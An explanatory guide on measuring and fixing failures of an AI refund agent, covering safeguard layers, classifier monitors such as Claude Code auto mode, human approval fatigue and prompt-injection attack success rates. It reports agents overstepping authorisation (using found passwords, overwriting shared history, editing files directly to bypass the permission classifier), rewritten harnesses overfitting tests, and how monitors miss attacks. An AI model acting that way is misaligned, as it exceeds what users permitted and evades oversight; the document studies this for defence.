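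Automated repair can improve results on the tasks used to develop a fix with little or no improvement on new ones. In harness evolution, a program repeatedly rewrites the software and instructions around a model to improve its results on a set of tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes a trial that used 45 programming tasks for the rewriting, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 new ones for the final test. The success rate on the new tasks changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 percentage points, although earlier experiments had shown clear gains on the tasks used for the rewriting.

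Even new test cases can be too similar to the old ones. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes an average of 89% of the gains from such rewriting to overfitting, meaning changes that exploit peculiarities of the test. Some rewritten versions contained ready-made solutions, which could also work on the held-out tasks because the same patterns ran through the whole benchmark. The shop therefore has reason to draw its fresh conversations from later weeks, since a sample from the same October sale would contain the same products and questions.

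If the forecast is right, 4,000 fresh conversations should produce about four forbidden refunds. The 95% confidence interval for four failures runs from 0.03% to 0.26%, which overlaps with the original interval of 0.16% to 0.52%, so the result would suggest an improvement without showing clearly how large it is. The developers can learn more from conversations in which the old agent would have retrieved the page. These make up about 40 in every 4,000 conversations, so the shop has about 2,000 of them a day. In 400 of them, the old agent would pay about 80 late refunds and the repaired one almost none.

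The random sample is still needed because it could reveal new failures caused by the fix. It also shows how much work remains, since even 0.1% is a hundred times the shop's limit.

### Writing the work item

The developers now know enough to write a work item, the entry in a team's task list that describes one job. Here is the one for the outdated page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A customer asks to return an item bought 31 to 60 days ago, and the agent retrieves the old returns page |
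| Behaviour | The agent pays the refund. It should explain the 30-day limit and check whether an exception applies |
| Harm | The shop loses money on about 400 refunds a day and rarely gets it back |
| Rate | 8 of 4,000 conversations, or 0.2% (95% interval 0.09% to 0.39%); 8 of the 40 in which the agent retrieved the page |
| Recipe | Restore the orders, help pages and date of each of the eight conversations. Use the recorded model version, prompt and settings. Run each conversation 50 times and count the late refunds |
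| Owner | The editor of the returns policy, with one named developer for the search system |
| Required change | Remove the old page from the search system, make the current policy the only source on returns, and withdraw any policy page that has passed its review date |
| Acceptance test | At most 2 late refunds in 400 fresh conversations that would have retrieved the page, and no rise in refusals to customers who are owed a refund |

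The recipe replaces the list of steps in an ordinary bug report. Developers should follow it on the unrepaired agent first and record the number of late refunds, so that they can compare it with the repaired agent's number.

The acceptance test allows two late refunds because the agent may still misread a date occasionally. The unrepaired agent would pay about 80, so it is unlikely to pass. Passing this test closes the work item, but it doesn't show that the agent meets the limit of two forbidden refunds a day, which would take a far larger test.

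The owner has to be someone who can make the change. If the shop assigned the outdated page to the team that maintains the model, that team would probably edit the prompt, because that is the part it controls. A guide from Atlassian, based on building AI features for its Confluence software, describes a way to divide the work that also works for the shop. Product managers wrote the quality rules, looked for the most obvious problem in each output, grouped the problems and decided which to fix first. Engineers changed the prompts and code, and every new type of failure became a test case.

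A language model can also produce work items. *Co-Harness* (2026) includes a form that a model fills in after reading a failed transcript. The model must pick a root cause from a fixed list, rate the severity, cite one specific event as evidence and propose an exact change. Only one of the six listed causes is an error by the agent itself. The others include ambiguous instructions, a wrongly described tool and a missing skill. The evidence requirement is the most useful part, because a developer can look up the event and check whether it supports the explanation.

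### Kinds of fix

The shop could deal with late refunds in at least eight ways.

| Fix | Strengths | Costs and side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Can change a habit everywhere, including in requests nobody has thought of | Slow and expensive, often possible only for the model's maker, and may change other behaviour |
| Change the prompt | Takes minutes and needs no new software | The model may ignore the instruction or apply it in the wrong places |
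| Repair the data | Removes the cause for every customer at once | Data goes out of date again, so someone has to maintain it |
| Put a rule in code | Applies every time, whatever the model writes | Covers only what a program can check, and can block harmless cases |
| Reduce permissions | Limits the harm even from failures nobody foresaw | The agent can do less, so staff have to do more |
| Make the action reversible | Gives the shop time to correct a mistake | Customers wait longer, and it helps only if someone checks in time |
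| Ask for confirmation | Lets a person stop a mistake before it takes effect | Slows down every case, and people may approve without reading |
| Remove the feature | Ends this failure for certain | Customers lose the service |

Most repairs are made outside the model. Aliabadi recorded 118 failures over about six weeks and fixed 57 by correcting the affected document or record, 38 with code and 23 with a written rule for the agents. This was one person's private system, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

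#### Retraining

The goblin case shows that retraining can change a model's behaviour widely, but that its effects can spread further than intended and that it takes time. OpenAI found that one of the rewards used to train the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The company had applied the reward only to that personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without the personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. However, GPT-5.5 was already in training when the cause was found, so for that model the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its programming agent. A shop that rents its model has even less control, since it may have to wait for the next version and then test everything again.

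#### Repairing data

Removing one outdated page takes a minute, but others will go out of date. Stale documentation was the largest group of failures in Aliabadi's records, with 48 of the 118, although 35 of those 48 came from one day of intensive checking. Each new automatic check stopped one kind of outdated statement, but another kind appeared within nine days. In a test where three models searched for 47 known outdated statements, the best model found about half in a single run, and all nine runs by the three models missed the same 12. The models did best when a statement contradicted another current document. The shop should therefore give every policy page a review date and have a program withdraw pages that pass it.

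#### Rules in code

A rule in code works reliably on the cases its author described. One of Aliabadi's programs blocked dangerous commands by looking for particular text. It stopped a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and would have missed a real forbidden command with an extra option in the middle. A refund limit can fail in the same way. If the payment program checks each refund separately, an agent could refund $80 on an order as two payments of $40 and stay under a $50 limit. The program has to compare the total refunded on the order with the limit.

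#### Asking for confirmation

Telling an agent to ask for confirmation is a much weaker safeguard than having a program wait for it. *SkillSecurer* (2026) repaired sets of agent instructions that an attacker could exploit. The harmful action occurred in 13 of 30 combinations of model and instructions before the repairs and in 3 afterwards. In one of those 3, the new text told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user to agree, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the risky program without doing either. In the other two, the new prohibition was in a troubleshooting section, and the agents acted without reaching it.

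The shop also has to choose who confirms each refund. A customer who is asked "Refund $40 for the blue kettle?" can catch a refund for the wrong order, but has no reason to object to one granted a month after the deadline. Only staff or a program can stop those late refunds.

### What a prompt patch can break

Changing the prompt is the quickest fix, and it often works on the failures that led to it. The shop could add the line "Never refund an item bought more than 30 days ago", and the agent would probably handle all eight conversations correctly. But it might also refuse a refund to a customer whose kettle broke after six weeks, while still under guarantee.

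Something similar happened with Claude Code. Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and the company released the change on 16 April 2026. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing individual lines from the prompt. One test showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt.

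*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a fix had a side effect. Commey added the same general rules to the prompts for several kinds of task. These included extracting details such as names and dates in a strict format, and answering questions from supplied documents while citing them.

| Model | Task | Passed before | Passed with the added rules |
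|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Extracting details | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Answering from documents | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Llama 3 | Extracting details | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Llama 3 | Answering from documents | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

A team that tested only Qwen's extraction would have judged the rules a success. With Llama 3, the same rules made little difference to either task. Commey also tried explicitly telling the models to keep to each task's own format and sources. Qwen still passed only 21 of the 30 document questions, so avoiding direct contradictions wasn't enough. These were small models running on a desktop computer, with one run per case, and larger models may react less strongly. The document test checked for citations and expected words, but not whether each claim was true.

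Patches can also interfere with each other. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a program that improved a telecoms customer-service agent in a simulated test, mainly by adding reminders to its instructions. The sixth reminder conflicted with earlier ones and cut the agent's compliance from 94.7% to 80.7%. The program had a safeguard against such losses, but it used pass@2, which requires only one success in two runs. If a task's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, its pass@2 falls only from 99% to 84%, so a single test will usually miss the change. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports that changes made to programming agents for one type of task also often harmed their performance on earlier types.

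Developers can limit the damage by keeping a regression suite, a set of tasks the agent already handles well, and running every task several times after each change. They should compare the share of successful runs on each task, because a simple pass or fail does not show gradual losses. For the refund agent, the suite should include valid late refunds, such as those under guarantee.

Developers also need to test old instructions. The rules in Aliabadi's system grew from about 4,900 words to 15,100 in six weeks, and nothing removed a rule when newer models stopped making the mistake that prompted it. Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to test whether the rule still helps. The 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

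### Choosing a fix

The choice depends partly on how easily someone can check the agent's work and whether they can undo it. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) use these two criteria in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* to decide how much freedom to give a model at each step of a process.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Give the model wide freedom and accept results automatically if they pass a check | Accept results, then review a sample or check them later |
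| Irreversible | Give the model little freedom and apply a strict check before the action | Have a person approve the action, or don't use a model for this step |

Before using the table, developers ask whether the step needs a model at all. Checking whether someone bought an item more than 30 days ago doesn't need one, because a few lines of code can do it and give the same answer every time.

The shop rarely recovers a refund once it has been paid, so payments belong in the bottom row. The payment program should check the purchase date, the amount and the owner of the order before it pays, since all three are easy to verify. The date check alone would have stopped the eight late refunds, even with the old page in place. If a customer has several orders, the program can ask which one to refund. It is much harder to establish whether a kettle arrived broken, so staff should approve those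 refunds. The agent's internal notes on each conversation are tedious to verify but easy to correct, so checking a weekly sample is enough.

Developers can also change a step so that it falls in a different part of the table. If the shop holds each refund for a day before sending the money, the payment is reversible for that day. If the agent must give an order number and choose a reason from a fixed list, its decision is easier to check. Both changes let the shop give the agent more freedom without accepting more risk.

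Mandl and colleagues derived this rule by reasoning about software development and haven't tested it in practice. The rule also leaves out severity and frequency. Few shops would pay staff to approve every $5 refund, even though they can't get the money back from the customer. The shop can approve small damage claims automatically up to a daily total and send the larger ones to staff.

A check also covers only what its author thought of. In an example from the paper, a payment system must reject invalid bank account numbers, but the requirement doesn't mention numbers typed in lower case. One version accepts them, another rejects them, and both pass every test. The shop's date check has the same weakness if it leaves out guarantees. The shop's developers should therefore write down the exceptions to the 30-day rule before writing the code, and have the policy editor confirm the list.

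## How much can checks and human reviewers be counted on to stop?

With the outdated returns page gone, the shop's agent will probably pay forbidden refunds in about 0.1% of conversations, or 200 a day. The shop will accept two a day, so something outside the model has to stop the other 198. A safeguard layer is anything outside the model that can stop a failure from doing harm, such as a check in code, a classifier, a permission limit or a human reviewer. Its catch rate is the share of failures it stops out of those that reach it.

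### Dividing the limit among layers

The shop plans two layers. A policy check in the payment program compares each refund with the order record before any money moves, and the developers assume it will stop 95% of forbidden refunds. Human reviewers then approve or reject the refunds that pass the check, and the developers assume they will stop 80% of the forbidden ones. The expected number of forbidden refunds left is

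200 × (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.80) = 200 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 2 a day.

The check leaves 10 a day and the reviewers leave 2 of those.

When planning, the developers do this calculation backwards. They start from the shop's limit of 1 forbidden refund in 100,000 conversations, which is based on the losses its managers will tolerate. The agent alone pays 1 in 1,000, so the check and the reviewers together may let through only 1 in 100 of those refunds. The developers can split that hundredfold reduction between the two layers as they like. Here the check has to cut failures by a factor of 20 and the reviewers have to cut the remaining failures by a factor of 5, so the people in charge of each layer have their own requirement.

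A forbidden refund goes out only if every layer of checks misses it, so the layers' miss rates multiply. The British regulators who certified Concorde instead divided their limit on the accident rate into shares that added up to it, because any one of 100 system failures could cause an accident by itself.

| The check stops | Reviewers stop | Forbidden refunds left per day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 4 |
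| 95% | 80% | 2 |
| 95% | 90% | 1 |
| 97.5% | 80% | 1 |

Raising the check's catch rate from 95% to 97.5% helps as much as raising the reviewers' from 80% to 90%, since each change halves that layer's misses. Developers should therefore compare layers by their miss rates and start with the one whose rate is easier to halve, which is often the code check.

The plan has no margin for error. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.1% estimate runs from about 0.03% to 0.26%, so even if both catch rates were exactly right, between 0.5 and 5 forbidden refunds a day could remain.

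Extra layers also block more valid refunds. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds a day, nearly all of them valid. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of those and the reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the rest, about 300 customers a day won't get money they are owed, which exceeds the shop's limit of 20 a day.

### When layers fail together

Multiplying the catch rates is correct only if reviewers catch forbidden refunds that pass the check as often as they catch forbidden refunds in general, and they may well catch them less often. Suppose a customer who bought two kettles asks to return "the kettle", and the agent refunds the wrong one. The refund passes the check because the order is recent, belongs to this customer and falls within the limit. A reviewer who looks at the same order record will probably approve it too.

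If reviewers stop only 40% of the forbidden refunds that pass the check, 6 a day remain, three times the limit. An ordinary test of the reviewers could easily hide this. Reviewers who catch 82% of the refunds that the check would also have stopped, and 40% of those it would have let through, catch 80% overall:

0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.80.

The two overall catch rates don't determine how many forbidden refunds get past both layers. The check misses 10 a day, and the reviewers would miss 40 if they saw all 200. Anywhere from 0 to 10 of the refunds the check misses could be among those 40. The figure of 2 assumes that the two layers' misses are independent.

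Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several layers at once. In the kettle example, a vague message misleads the agent, and the resulting error doesn't look suspicious in later checks or review. A wrong delivery date in the order database would have the same effect, because the agent, the check and the reviewer all rely on that date. Adding a third layer that reads the same record would barely help. Having the customer select the order on screen would be better, as would giving the reviewer the original conversation as well as the order record.

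#### Measuring the catch rate that matters

The shop needs a conditional catch rate, which is the share of failures a layer stops among those that got past the earlier layers. To measure this rate for reviewers, evaluators have to give them forbidden refunds that the check has let through. A random test of 4,000 conversations would contain only about four forbidden refunds, and the check lets through only about one in twenty, so evaluators have to produce such cases deliberately. They can run the agent many times on conversations like the ones that failed before, put the resulting refunds through the check, and keep the forbidden ones that pass.

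They then mix these cases into the reviewers' normal work without announcing it, with the payment switched off. The cases should be rare, because reviewers who expect every tenth refund to be forbidden will look harder than usual. If reviewers catch 20 out of 50, the conditional catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. Across that interval, between 4.5 and 7.4 forbidden refunds a day would remain.

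### A classifier in place of a human reviewer

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about one such layer. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running most commands or changing files. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and made the default on most individual and team plans in August, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an action:

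1. Actions that only read or search files run at once.
2. Changes to files inside the project also run at once, because developers can review them later and undo them through version control.
3. Everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier is a language model. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, it evaluates the action again with written reasoning, and the second answer replaces the first. If the action is still blocked, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

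| Test set | Measure | First answer only | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a password the agent happened to find. Either of the shop's two layers can stop a refund, so together they let through fewer forbidden refunds but block more valid ones. Auto mode, by contrast, blocks an action only if both answers favour blocking it, which removes most false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions.

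The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use and also the least certain. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. If a layer with that miss rate checked the refund agent's actions, it could let through anywhere from 16 to 60 of the 200 forbidden refunds. The 6.6% can't come from a single pass over 52 actions, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but real leaks may not resemble the generated ones.

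In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) and Claude overwrites the project's shared history, the classifier treats the request as permission. This looks like a common-cause failure, because the agent and the classifier both misread the same vague request.

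Anthropic deliberately removed one other shared cause. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. The agent's own argument for a bad decision therefore can't mislead the classifier too. In Anthropic's tests, adding the missing text made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Without that text, however, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If Claude cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up that ID or made it up.

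### Why another test found 81% missed

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found a far higher miss rate. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Many of the requests were vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, they decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked on the requests in isolated copies of the systems and attempted 253 actions that changed something.

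Of these, 142 affected items the agent had no permission to touch, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| Route | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Commands, which the classifier examines | 91 | 64 | 70% |

The file edits show a gap in coverage. When the expected command was missing, Claude often opened the file that listed the jobs or stored objects and changed it directly. Auto mode treats such an edit as ordinary programming. A layer's catch rate has to count the failures that bypass the layer, or the rate will be too high. If the shop's reviewers see only refunds above $50, every forbidden refund below that amount counts as a miss.

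The coverage gap explains only part of the difference, since the classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe commands it examined. The test was designed to put permitted and forbidden items side by side, with names that differed by a letter or two. A classifier can hardly tell these items apart without the list of jobs and their owners. The classifier also blocked 32% of the harmless commands it examined, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's sample of real actions. In this test, auto mode increased the share of tasks that Claude completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

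Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict the 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of work.

Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. As of April 2026, the stress test covers one model and four invented workplaces. Another model judged the actions and agreed with a human on 44 of 50. A team whose users give loose instructions about shared systems should plan for a miss rate well above 17%.

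### A blind spot that several layers share

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why adding more classifiers may not help. The command "make clean" normally deletes files that a computer can regenerate, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, so it can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. An approver that reads only the command sees the same text in both cases.

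The researchers built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deletes or overwrites something important, and paired each with a safe version in which the same command does no harm. Without any approver, 72% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With five existing approvers that judge the text, between 63% and 94% did. A stricter approver that read the whole conversation reduced the harm rate to 18%, but also blocked 62% of the safe versions.

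The researchers' own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy first and gives the approver a short report of the changes. Harm fell to 8%, and Caper blocked only 1% of the safe twins. Auto mode was among the five approvers, at 63%, but the researchers ran it with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so that figure doesn't describe the product Anthropic sells. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, and a tool that is harmless in the trial run could still cause harm later.

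For the shop, this means showing reviewers the effect of a refund as well as the agent's reason for it. The payment program can show the price of the order, the amount already refunded and the number of days since purchase.

### How well people catch rare dangers

People review actions badly when they have to approve many harmless ones, so human approval is a weaker standard for a classifier than it may seem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on programming tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

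The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline called approval fatigue. Part of the decline may reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get through more of them.

In the same experiment, auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of them, or about 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. If the testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands getting through would have fallen only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

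The comparison probably makes auto mode look better than it is. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The swapped command was also unrelated to the user's request, so the test didn't cover the classifier's usual mistake, which is to infer too much permission from a request. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and didn't report in its article how many different commands the 1,053 testers saw. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so far below the shop's assumed 80% that the shop can't use its figure without measuring it.

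Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The settings users choose are stronger evidence of carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

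The shop's reviewers would face a similar task, with about 10,000 refunds a day, of which 10 are forbidden. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time reviewers, and a reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time. Suppose the shop instead sends reviewers only the 500 most suspicious refunds, which include 8 of the 10 forbidden ones. Reviewers can then spend longer on each refund, and about one in 60 of those they see is forbidden. But the other two forbidden refunds never reach them, so the shop meets its limit only if reviewers catch all eight.

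People do seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with the experiment if there are few enough such changes for people to read properly.

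### When most alarms are false

As with the shop's automated grader, most alarms are false when harmful cases are rare, even at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. A million actions then include 100 harmful ones, and a classifier with an 83% catch rate blocks 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. Only 83 of about 4,083 blocks are correct, which is about 2%. In general, if r is the share of actions that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate,

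share of blocks that are correct = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f).

| Harmful actions | Correct blocks per million actions | False alarms per million actions | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |

The share of harmful actions, called the base rate, depends heavily on the work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compares Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the instructions spell out what the agent may do. Overeager behaviour rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the instructions left this out. A team therefore can't take its base rate or its failure rate from someone else's tests.

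At the lowest base rate in the table, 49 out of 50 blocks would be false alarms, and a person who had to judge every block would soon learn to override them. Auto mode avoids most of this by returning the block to Claude, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt. A false alarm is more serious in a shop, where it can leave a customer without a refund.

The number of blocks is also a poor measure of whether a layer works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But a false alarm rate of 0.4% would alone give a session with 26 harmless actions a 10% chance of at least one block. Someone has to read a sample of the blocks to find out how many were right.

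### Safeguards that don't depend on a judgement

On the day auto mode came out, the software developer Simon Willison objected to it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). He doesn't trust AI-based protection against hostile instructions because it isn't deterministic, so the same action may get a different verdict another time. He wants programming agents to run by default in a sandbox, where fixed rules limit which files they can reach and which connections they can make.

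Anthropic agrees with part of this. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says the classifier may let some risky actions through and recommends isolated environments. However, Anthropic also describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain. Users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. When Willison asked in July how Anthropic's staff use Claude Code safely, Cat Wu of Anthropic replied that almost all of them use auto mode, and that the main risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer.

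That reply compares auto mode with people who click "approve", whereas Willison's objection compares it with a sandbox. By August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have run, and asked for more independent confirmation. Anthropic's case is strongest for users who would otherwise switch off all protection, since a sandbox doesn't protect someone who finds it too much trouble to use.

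Users can combine a permission mode with a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the permission mode controls whether Claude asks before an action, and the sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. The documentation lists a sandbox as optional in auto mode. Claude Code also has fixed rules that block particular tools in every mode, regardless of the classifier's output. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which protection should be on by default.

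A deterministic safeguard can still be unreliable. A classifier that always gave the same answer for the same action would miss the same dangerous actions every time. The advantage of a sandbox or a permission limit is that engineers can work out beforehand what it will never allow, provided they have built it correctly, whereas they can only estimate how often a classifier will be wrong.

This matters most for the disclosure of home addresses. The shop tolerates one case a year, and without checks the agent might cause 73. A classifier that missed 5.7% of them, as auto mode did with synthetic leaks, would let through about four a year. Restricting the agent to the current customer's record would prevent them all.

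A sandbox can't solve the refund problem the same way, because the agent has to be able to pay refunds and a forbidden $40 payment looks much like a permitted one. The shop needs layers of checks that judge each case, and it needs to measure their catch rates. It can also limit the loss in case every layer fails at once. If it normally pays 10,000 refunds a day, totaling $400,000, the payment program can stop at $500,000 until a person finds out why the total is so high.

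## What changes when someone is trying to make the system fail?

The shop measured its failure rate of 0.3% on past conversations, and most of the customers in them weren't trying to cheat. Someone who wants money they aren't owed chooses messages that might work, tries again after a refusal and learns from each reply. A random sample of past conversations contains little of this behavior, so the shop can't use the rate to predict how often such a person will succeed.

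An attacker's choice of request can greatly affect how often the attack succeeds. If the agent's failures are concentrated in the 0.6% of conversations that fail half the time, an attacker who discovers which requests are affected will succeed in about half of their attempts, even though the average failure rate is still 0.3%.

Retries matter even when the agent isn't especially vulnerable to any one request. If each attempt to cheat the agent has an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 9.5% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 succeeds about 63% of the time. An attacker can use a program to make 1,000 attempts overnight, far more than most customers would make.

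Evaluators therefore measure attacks separately. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to break the system that succeed, for a stated attacker and number of attempts. A percentage without those two details is almost useless, because the same system can score near 0% or near 100% depending on who attacks it and how many times they try.

### Published rates for prompt injection

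In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. Anthropic reports that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 when it worked in a web browser with the company's improved safeguards. The attacker adjusted its attacks to the system it faced and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The rate was 8.0% without safeguards and 7.6% with the older ones.

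Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers several settings. The figures below are for the model with extended reasoning on. "Computer use" means operating programs through the screen, as a person would.

| Setting | Attacker | Added safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Adaptive, 10 attempts per scenario | None | 3.70% of attempts, in 11 scenarios |
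| Browser, same scenarios | Adaptive, 10 attempts per scenario | Auto mode | None |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adaptive, developed against earlier models, 200 attempts per scenario | None | 0.56% of attempts, in 13 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | None | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 scenario |
| Mixed tasks, 28 scenarios | Fixed set of 1,130 attacks | None | 0.2% with one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |

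The result of zero attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that it holds only with auto mode, which here combines the classifier that blocks risky actions with a scan of incoming text. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a result of zero would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.8% of those situations. The test also differs from the one for Opus 4.5, so the fall from 1.4% to zero doesn't measure progress between the two models. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8 on the same 129 scenarios, and 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards.

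The coding and computer-use rows have almost the same attack success rate per attempt, but the attacker broke about a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer-use scenarios. All of the roughly 15 computer-use successes came from that scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. A company would be badly exposed if its agent did that task every day, but might not be exposed at all if its agent never did it. Evaluators should report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success.

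A rate measured in one setting is also a poor guide to the rate in another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in the browser. VentureBeat quotes a similar contrast from the system card for Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

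### What more attempts add

If 0.2% of single attempts against Opus 5 succeed, at least one of 15 independent attempts should succeed about 3.0% of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁵). The measured rate is 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even a single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. Other models show the same pattern. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a different test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

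| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely reason is that the model is more vulnerable in some situations than others, just as the refund agent's failures cluster on certain requests. If an attacker's first attempt fails, the model is probably strong in that situation, so the next attempt is less likely than average to succeed. Suppose each attempt succeeds 6% of the time in 3.3% of situations and never in the rest. Overall, one attempt then succeeds 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 succeeds 2.0% of the time, which matches Opus 5. The success rate would never exceed 3.3%, however many attempts the attacker made. Real situations surely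 don't divide this neatly, but this unevenness is why the curve flattens as attempts increase.

Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker's chance of success started at 0.2% and rose by 0.2 percentage points after every failure, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 22%. The real success rate can therefore be higher or lower than the independence formula gives. The formula is a rough first estimate, and evaluators need to replace it with a measurement at the number of attempts an attacker could really make.

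### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The 2.0% comes from a fixed set of attacks, which stays the same even when the attacks fail. People usually write such attacks against earlier systems, so developers have time to train new models to resist them. A good score shows that the old attacks no longer work, but a real attacker can study the current defence and keep only the attacks that get past it.

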